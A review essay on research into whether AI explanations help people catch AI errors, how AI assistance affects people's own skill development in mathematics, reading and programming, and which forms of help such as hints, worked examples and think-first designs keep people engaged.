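*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential paper, supported the second possibility. It reported user studies on three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI was more accurate than both the person and the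 team, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can quickly trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

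Most explanations in the research literature are less useful than this. For example, an AI that misclassifies a negative movie review as positive might highlight a sentence praising the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but the reader has to read the rest to find out that the reviewer hated the movie.

A small change to the question can also make an explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, a path to one exit proves only that this exit can be reached. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest paths to all three. Even in the simpler maze, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way out, so a reader who finds a bad step may still have to solve the problem themselves, and may wrongly reject a correct answer.

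Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the team outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, teams without explanations did too. However, Fok and Weld classified the results after they were known. They also counted written arguments for logic problems as not allowing verification, although a reader could in principle check them line by line.

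Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reported one of the five successes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, if it makes checking much easier. Many explanations don't make it much easier. For instance, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as much effort as answering the question yourself.

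In the first experiment of one study, 340 people judged which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, while the others also saw a highlighted path. The path made no notable difference on grids of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced over-reliance on grids of 50 by 50. The researchers had expected it to help on the 25 by 25 mazes too. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when explanations were easier to check, and also fell when people earned more for correct answers.

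These results show that people will check an answer when checking is easy enough and worth the trouble. But every wrong path in the experiment went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. A language model's wrong solution may not contain such an obvious mistake, as in the problem about Shawna's father.

### Planted errors in school mathematics

Readers can check each calculation in a written solution but may lose track of where the numbers came from. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better layout would help. They analyzed results from 125 undergraduates, each of whom reviewed ten solutions to grade-school word problems. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

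Each student used one of four formats. One was plain text. The other three were interactive, with color-coded quantities and a summary of the problem beside the solution. Of these three, one showed the text a step at a time, one turned the steps into lines of simplified computer code, and one drew them as a graph, with quantities as nodes and calculations as links.

| Format | Correct judgments | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
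|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats significantly outperformed plain text on both measures of accuracy. The graph's lead over the other two in judging solutions was not significant, nor was the difference in time between any two formats. The paper also gives the same overall test result (*H* = 13.12, *p* = 0.004) for judgments, faulty steps and time. Three different measurements would almost never produce the same result, so at least some of these are probably copying errors.

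A more serious problem is that nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained a planted error. The first column of results, which the paper's abstract calls an error detection rate, also includes judgments of the one correct solution. A student who marked everything "incorrect" without reading it would score 90 percent, higher than any of the four groups. The interactive formats might therefore have raised scores partly by making students more suspicious. Each group judged only about 30 correct solutions, too few to estimate precisely how often students rejected good work.

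Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted each student to see all nine types of error, and adding nine correct solutions would have made the test tiring. They could instead have given each student five correct solutions and five wrong ones, varying the types of error between students.

The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who rejected every solution and guessed the faulty step would be right only 14 to 25 percent of the time. The increase from 66 to 85 percent is good evidence that the graph helped students find errors. It is less clear whether people would look as carefully in everyday use, when most of the AI's answers are right.

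Since every student saw steps, the experiment cannot show whether steps are better than a bare answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 percent of answers correctly without a written justification and 80.9 percent with one. Each student made eight judgments in each condition, so the difference is only four judgments out of 152, which is not evidence that justifications harm accuracy. These students could evidently do much of the mathematics themselves, which left little for the justifications to add.

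### Missing steps and confident wording

Readers may find it harder to notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one situation, shown as a picture and some text, with an AI's moral judgment of it and the AI's reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted error, which could be a missing premise, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the judgment and how much they trusted the system.

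| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row shows how often people reported an error that wasn't there. People reported errors only 24 percentage points more often than that when a premise was missing, but more than 50 points more often for the other errors. Omissions were also the most common type of error in the reasoning the researchers examined from six models.

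Park and colleagues conclude that people often base their trust on whether they agree with the verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), but "regardless" is too strong, because trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. People who reported errors also tended to agree with and trust the AI less, as careful readers should. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that most people miss omissions and trust the AI almost as much as when nothing is left out.

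The researchers also varied the wording. Confident phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording, but had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. This estimate combines responses to sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less likely to object in general, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

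### Explanations compared with source text

An explanation is easier to check if the reader can compare it with the evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check information that an AI had extracted from three news articles about conservation, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30 percent of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant, and a third saw only an AI's explanation.

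| What people could consult | Average time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The last two columns follow from the published averages. If *A* is a group's accuracy and *P* is the proportion of answers it accepted, the proportion of wrong answers it caught is

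0.5 + (*A* − *P*)/0.6

when 30 percent of answers are wrong. The explanation group accepted 86.5 percent of answers, so it caught about 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6, or 40 percent, of the wrong ones.

People who read the explanations accepted nearly every answer, and Irons and colleagues confirm that they were significantly worse at catching wrong ones. Their accuracy suffered mainly on lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, and not on simple facts. Because the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, the explanations would have looked better in a study that measured only accuracy and speed.

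The experiment was a hard test of explanations. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against the wrong answers. They told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. People who thought they were reading an independent check had good reason to rely on it, and they had no article to compare it with.

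*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no such harm when the evidence was close at hand. In the study, 208 online workers assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open two evidence documents in the same window.

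| Written explanation | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how people used the verdicts. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but they could have missed a small increase in over-reliance. Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. This did not noticeably affect their decisions, perhaps because the explanations identified the important passages and one document was often enough.

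These two studies probably disagree mainly because they differed in how available the evidence was. Warren and colleagues put short documents next to the explanations that referred to them, so a reader could catch a misinterpretation by checking the document. All but three participants opened some of the evidence, whereas in earlier studies only 10 to 28 percent of people followed links to outside sources.

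The fact-checking study's task also made it easier to resist the AI. Participants could choose to do "more research" instead of using the AI's verdict, so they could decline bad advice without deciding that it was wrong. In the first version, people had to say whether the claim was true and had no time limit. Several concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. With short documents and plenty of time, people may not need the explanation.

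Both studies recruited members of the public, so expertise does not explain their disagreement, but the findings may not apply to experts. A professional fact-checker might know which sources to doubt, and a scientist might notice that an explanation had left out an important condition. The students in the mathematics studies had relevant knowledge, but the problems were often within their abilities. None of these experiments tested specialists on problems they could not solve, where the written steps might be the only evidence available.

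### Measuring whether explanations reveal errors

Overall accuracy can hide missed errors, so Zhu and colleagues propose a measure of "error verifiability". Readers judge each answer without an explanation and then with one. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the first judgment was correct. The score is the rate at which readers judge answers correctly with the explanation, averaged across the four groups.

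Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and a reader judges them as follows:

| Type of answer | Number | Judged correctly with the explanation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and accepted at first | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Right, but rejected at first | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Wrong, and rejected at first | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Wrong, but accepted at first | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The reader's first judgments were correct for 80 + 5 = 85 answers. With explanations, the total rises to 76 + 8 + 3 + 1 = 88, although the reader now catches four errors instead of five. The error verifiability score is

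(0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.20)/4 ≈ 0.64.

Someone who accepted everything would be right 90 percent of the time but score only (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so agreeing with an AI that is usually right earns no credit. A reader who ignored the explanations and kept the same judgments would also score 0.5.

The score depends partly on the reader's ability, not just on the quality of the explanation. A strong mathematician who solved every problem from scratch the second time would score well even if the explanations were useless. The score is most informative when the same readers, or equally capable ones, judge different explanations.

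Zhu and colleagues used language models as the readers in most of their experiments, after finding that the models' judgments agreed moderately well with those of the 19 students. They tested explanations from seven models on five sets of questions. The more accurate models tended to score lower on error verifiability, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Training can also make wrong answers harder to spot. Training a small model, Tulu3.1-8B, on people's preferences between answers reduced the success rate on school mathematics from 72 to 60 percent for wrong answers that readers had at first accepted.

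Rewriting the explanations as numbered steps slightly lowered the scores on school mathematics for all three models tested. Zhou and colleagues had success with interactive formats, whose color-coding and diagrams may have helped students keep track of information that was already there. A language model is unlikely to benefit from these features in the way a person might, so the two results may not conflict.

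Adding new information helped more. For math problems, the researchers compared each solution with other attempts at the same one and rewrote the explanation to mention any disagreements. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. The second method requires a fact-checker with more knowledge than the model being checked, so it may not be available for the most advanced systems.

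### Evidence from hundreds of studies

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, so they give a broader but less detailed picture. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 74 studies. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Both measure differences in performance in standard deviations, which makes studies with different scoring systems comparable.

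| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People generally do better with an AI than alone, but on average the team does worse than the better partner alone. In the 2024 analysis, explanations did not account for the differences between studies. In the 2026 analysis, working with an AI improved people's performance more when the AI explained itself (*p* = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar benefit when they compare teams with the better partner.

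The gain over working alone is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors, because people may simply have accepted more advice from an AI that was better than they were. The finding is also exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

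Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 studies from the 2024 analysis and found that the effect of explanations may depend on feedback. Only ten of the studies had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Teams given both explanations and feedback scored 0.30 standard deviations above the better partner, although the 95 percent credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Teams given explanations without feedback scored 0.31 below it, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11.

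Feedback could plausibly teach people which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. However, the positive estimate comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants. Feedback is also hard to provide for the most difficult problems, because someone has to know the correct answers.

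## What happens to people's own skill when an AI supplies the steps?

People can lose skill even when they use an AI that never makes mistakes, but they cannot over-rely on it, because over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer. A student who copies 12 correct answers from an AI has not over-relied on it, but has missed practice that might have helped with the 13th problem. Loss of skill can also lead to over-reliance later, because someone who cannot do the mathematics is less likely to notice the AI's mistakes.

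People can lose skill by forgetting something they once knew how to do, or by failing to learn something they would otherwise have learned. Most experiments compare people who practiced with an AI to people who practiced without one, so they mainly measure missed learning.

### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 increasingly difficult fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each solution, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not reduce their pay, so the researchers treated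 skipping as a sign of giving up.

People who had lost access to the AI solved fewer of the final problems than the control group (57 percent compared with 74) and skipped more (20 percent compared with 11).

Liu and colleagues point out a serious flaw in this comparison. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could meet that standard by copying from it. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, about 44 more AI users would have been removed. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other AI users must have averaged about 75 percent, which is no worse than the control group. That assumption is extreme, but because it is possible, the first experiment cannot establish harm by itself.

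The second experiment, with 667 people, began with three easy problems that everyone attempted without AI. The researchers excluded people who got all three wrong, and this time they lost similar shares of the two groups, about 12 and 13 percent. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which they removed at the same time as the AI. A third experiment repeated the design with reading comprehension questions.

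| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after losing AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the second experiment, which had a better design, the gap in fraction problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. It was still significant (*p* = 0.019), and a similar gap remained among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping was not significant (*p* = 0.24). These results are good evidence of a modest loss in performance, but weak evidence that people gave up more easily.

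Some of the 6 points may also come from remembering a particular problem. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. The controls had worked on it themselves, while many of the AI users had probably copied the answer.

The reading experiment gives better evidence about effort. Participants answered five practice questions and then three more without AI, and the AI users skipped significantly more often (*p* = 0.008), counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Five questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading, so the AI users probably did worse because they tried less hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do, but they tested neither explanation. Participants may also have been annoyed to lose their help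 partway through a task that paid the same however well they did.

### Asking for answers or for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used it.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 (12%) | 89% | 7% |
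| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who took answers did worst, and people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are safe or that answers are harmful. Those who ignored the AI had much the same practice as the control group, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher. The AI is unlikely to have caused that difference, so people who were better at fractions, or more determined, were probably more likely to do without help.

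The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start. But three easy problems are a crude measure of ability, and researchers can learn little from them about who would find the harder ones tiring and ask for the answer. Researchers have to control what kind of help people get to separate the effect of the help from the effect of who chose it.

### Changing the price of help

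In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 participants solve puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In the middle period, one group had no help. The other two could press a button to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object. Participants earned one point for solving a puzzle and lost 0.1 points per reveal in one group and 0.18 in the other.

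People made an average of 6.67 requests for help when it was cheap and 3.33 when it was expensive. All three groups improved with practice, but people with cheap help improved least. From the first period to the last, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32 for people with cheap help, 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.95 for people with no help.

These differences are weak evidence because they come from one-sided tests with a lenient threshold of *p* < 0.10. The three groups were equally accurate at the end. The clearest difference was in speed. In the last period, the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, and the group without AI took 92.

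The share of time a person spent working before asking for help predicted how much they improved, though only just, while the number of requests did not. In the researchers' model, one more minute of independent work out of the 20 minutes was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers.

This fits the idea that people should think first and ask later, but nobody assigned participants to think for longer. The measure also counts the 75 of 124 participants who never asked for help, including everyone without access to the AI, as having worked alone the whole time. The result therefore partly compares users with non-users, and it can't show that someone who wants help would learn more by waiting.

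### A school trial with two kinds of tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that controlled the kind of help students received. The trial, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and exam scores both counted toward students' grades, so the students had more reason to try than the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

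The researchers assigned whole classes to practice in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others had "GPT Base", an ordinary chat window where GPT-4 had brief instructions to act as a tutor. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

| Practiced with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
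|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Each AI group's score is the control average plus the estimated effect of its tool. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but barely changed exam scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were helping students learn.

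The tools differed in accuracy as well as in what they revealed to students. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base was right only 51 percent of the time when asked for an answer, so it might have taught students faulty methods. To check, the researchers compared problems where it made more errors with problems where it made fewer. When its logic was often wrong, students did worse on the practice problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as logical errors, although students should have found arithmetic errors easier to correct.

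Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was copying, which kept students from engaging with the material. The second fraction experiment supports this interpretation, because its AI had the right answers and people still did worse after losing it.

Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, although they had. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. A better tutor might improve learning as well as avoid harm.

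### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something they might need at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All of the programmers then took a quiz without AI.

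Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average quiz scores as 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the group without AI. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but not significantly so. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, but their group still did better on the quiz, which covered both tasks.

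The largest gap was on debugging, or finding out why code fails. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding the concepts on the quiz, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned those concepts by fixing the errors.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and identified six ways of using the AI.

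| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
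| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are very small, and people again chose their own approach. Someone who was already lost would be more likely to keep asking for fixes, so the confusion behind the low score in the last row may be partly a cause of that behavior rather than a result. The recordings suggest that slowing people down is not enough, because those who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

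The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the 67 percent for programmers without AI. Similarly, people who asked for hints in the fraction experiment matched the controls, and students who used GPT Tutor in the Turkish school matched those who used books and notes. In these studies, the better ways of using AI preserved learning but did not clearly increase it. However, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* found that help designed for tutoring outperformed no help.

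### Changes in ordinary studying

These experiments are all small or brief compared with the amount of studying that students now do with AI available. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students must solve by adjusting a plot on the screen. A change that affected both types equally, such as a weaker group of students, would not alter the difference between them.

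In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3 percent in high school and 9.0 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. On college placement tests, students became relatively faster at word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when someone was watching. That makes it unlikely that they had simply become quicker at solving them.

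The researchers measured learning with 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions from supervised placement tests. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent (*p* = 0.037), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 44 percent. If 60 percent of students had answered a question correctly before, this drop would reduce that to about 53 percent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent.

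Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use is the only explanation they can identify for the whole pattern, including the fall in supervised scores and the rise in unsupervised ones. The rise does suggest that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but they could do that whatever caused the fall. If students had become worse at word problems because they were reading less, for example, their supervised scores would have fallen, and chatbots could still have raised their unsupervised ones.

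The records also don't show who used AI, and the study times and test results come from different populations. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study gives good evidence that students now study differently and weaker evidence that they learn less as a result, though the weaker evidence is consistent with the school trial.

### Does every skill need keeping?

Some lost skills may not matter. Typing has reduced the need for handwriting, and an adult who forgets how to divide fractions can use a calculator. A programmer who can always get an AI to use Trio may have no reason to learn it. InfoQ (2026) quotes a narrower objection from the writer Tom Smykowski, who says that Shen and Tamkin measured how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general.

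This reply is strongest when the tool is reliable and always available, and when no other skill depends on the one that people give up. Liu and colleagues note that students need fractions to learn algebra, so the same loss matters more to a child than to most adults. Bastani and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots use autopilot less, so that they can still fly safely if it fails. They also argue that ChatGPT differs from a calculator because it is often wrong. That was a good argument about GPT-4 in 2023, but it is weaker for school mathematics now that newer models make far fewer mistakes.

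Shen and Tamkin accept part of the reply, since they left code writing out of their quiz because a programmer can easily look up the correct syntax. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to supervise an AI that writes the code. But their results suggest that these skills are hard to separate from code writing. If programmers learn debugging by writing code and getting it wrong, they can't expect to keep that skill when an AI writes the code for them.

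Rismanchian and colleagues distinguish between offloading a narrow task and "cognitive surrender", in which a person hands over the reasoning as well. A student who uses a calculator still has to decide which numbers to multiply, while a student who pastes the whole problem into an AI does not. The distinction is useful, but they also say that calculators did not cause a comparable decline in retention. Their data begin in 2015, long after calculators became common, so the data cannot support that comparison.

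People may also gain more than they lose. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 36.9 percent of 331 Microsoft developers described using AI to do work they couldn't do before, and developers also described learning new skills with it. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), however, most junior developers said that learning with AI tended to be shallower. The Turkish students misjudged their own learning, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on either set of reports. Even if people do harder work with AI, as they report, that would not show they could do it alone, though for some jobs that may not matter.

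### From one session to years of use

Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterward. Shen and Tamkin's whole experiment took about an hour, and the Turkish students took each exam right after practicing. None of these studies can show whether a small gap would grow with daily use or disappear after an evening of practice.

Each time an AI supplies the steps, a student could end up less prepared for the next topic and more inclined to ask for help again. But people may also learn to use AI better. Over the four school sessions, students with GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help with their own attempts instead of just asking for the answer.

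The experiments also provide little evidence about how quickly experts lose skills they already have. More than half of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had at least seven years of experience, but the quiz tested a library that was new to them. To measure skill loss, a study would need to follow people who had mastered a skill and then stopped practicing it because an AI was doing it for them.

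The tools and the work are also changing. The programmers in the experiment had to write requests to a chat assistant and put its code into their own files. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents that can complete a whole task with little human involvement. But someone who directs agents for several years might become better at defining problems and judging finished work, and a quiz about a code library would not measure that.

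## Which ways of giving steps keep people thinking and in charge?

In the 1980s, education researchers John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra beginners learned more efficiently by studying worked examples (problems with complete solutions) than by solving the same problems themselves. A beginner without a method has to search for one, which leaves less attention for understanding it. Michelene Chi and colleagues later found that the students who learned the most from worked physics examples were those who explained the steps to themselves as they read.

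Worked examples become less useful as learners improve, and can eventually hold them back. Someone who already knows the method gains little from reading it again and loses the practice. Teachers can respond by "fading" the help, which means leaving more steps out of each new example until the learner is solving whole problems. Here are three levels of help with the equation 3(*x* − 2) = 2*x* + 5:

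| Type of help | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Full solution | Multiply out the bracket: 3*x* − 6 = 2*x* + 5. Subtract 2*x* from both sides: *x* − 6 = 5. Add 6 to both sides: *x* = 11. |
| Partly completed solution | Multiply out the bracket: 3*x* − 6 = 2*x* + 5. Subtract 2*x* from both sides: ____. Then ____. |
| Hint | Start by removing the bracket. Which terms does the 3 multiply? |

The hint addresses a common mistake, writing 3*x* − 2 instead of 3*x* − 6. It won't much help a student who has never seen an equation like this, while a student who has solved fifty doesn't need the full solution. An AI that gives everyone the same steps will therefore give some people too much help and others too little. Giving everyone hints doesn't solve this either, since the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial did not clearly improve learning.

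### Making people think first

Chatbots usually show an answer and its steps together, so a reader can accept the answer before thinking about the problem. Cognitive forcing means making people think first. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied it to AI advice.

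They analyzed answers from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or commit to their own answer first. The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient, and it combines these last three designs because they did not differ significantly.

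| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | – | 72% | 67% |

The last row can be calculated from the first two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. For the think-first designs, this gives (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27)/0.75 = 0.67.

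Thinking first clearly reduced over-reliance, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost because of bad advice. It also did not improve overall accuracy, apparently because people used good advice slightly less.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found a better balance. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each. Half of the advice each trainee saw was misleading. For example, one scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random.

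| | Judged first (72 people) | Saw the advice first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan and reason, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct plan and reason, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, people who judged first did about as well as a separate group with no AI. The difference under good advice was not significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 percentage points, and Yan did not preregister the analysis.

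Whether thinking first improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it raises a person's accuracy by *g* points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the AI is right. If the AI is right a fraction *p* of the time, thinking first helps only if

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

In the meal experiment, *g* was 19 and *l* was about 5, so thinking first would help if the AI were right less than about 79 percent of the time. For the trainee teachers, *g* was 16.2 and *l* was 1, so the limit is about 94 percent. If the true loss under good advice were 12 points, the limit would fall to about 57 percent. By these rough estimates, thinking first could lower accuracy on tasks where AI is now nearly always right. It might still be worthwhile for someone who wants to keep a skill, or when accepting a single error would have serious consequences.

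Making people more selective about the advice they use has also proved difficult in other experiments. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a study in which 400 online workers answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in pictures. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was good half the time. One version of the advice gave the argument or the intermediate calculations but left out the answer, so people had to work it out. On the logic questions, people who saw this version were significantly better at resisting bad advice, but they also tended to use less of the good advice. Their overall ability to tell good advice from bad did not significantly improve.

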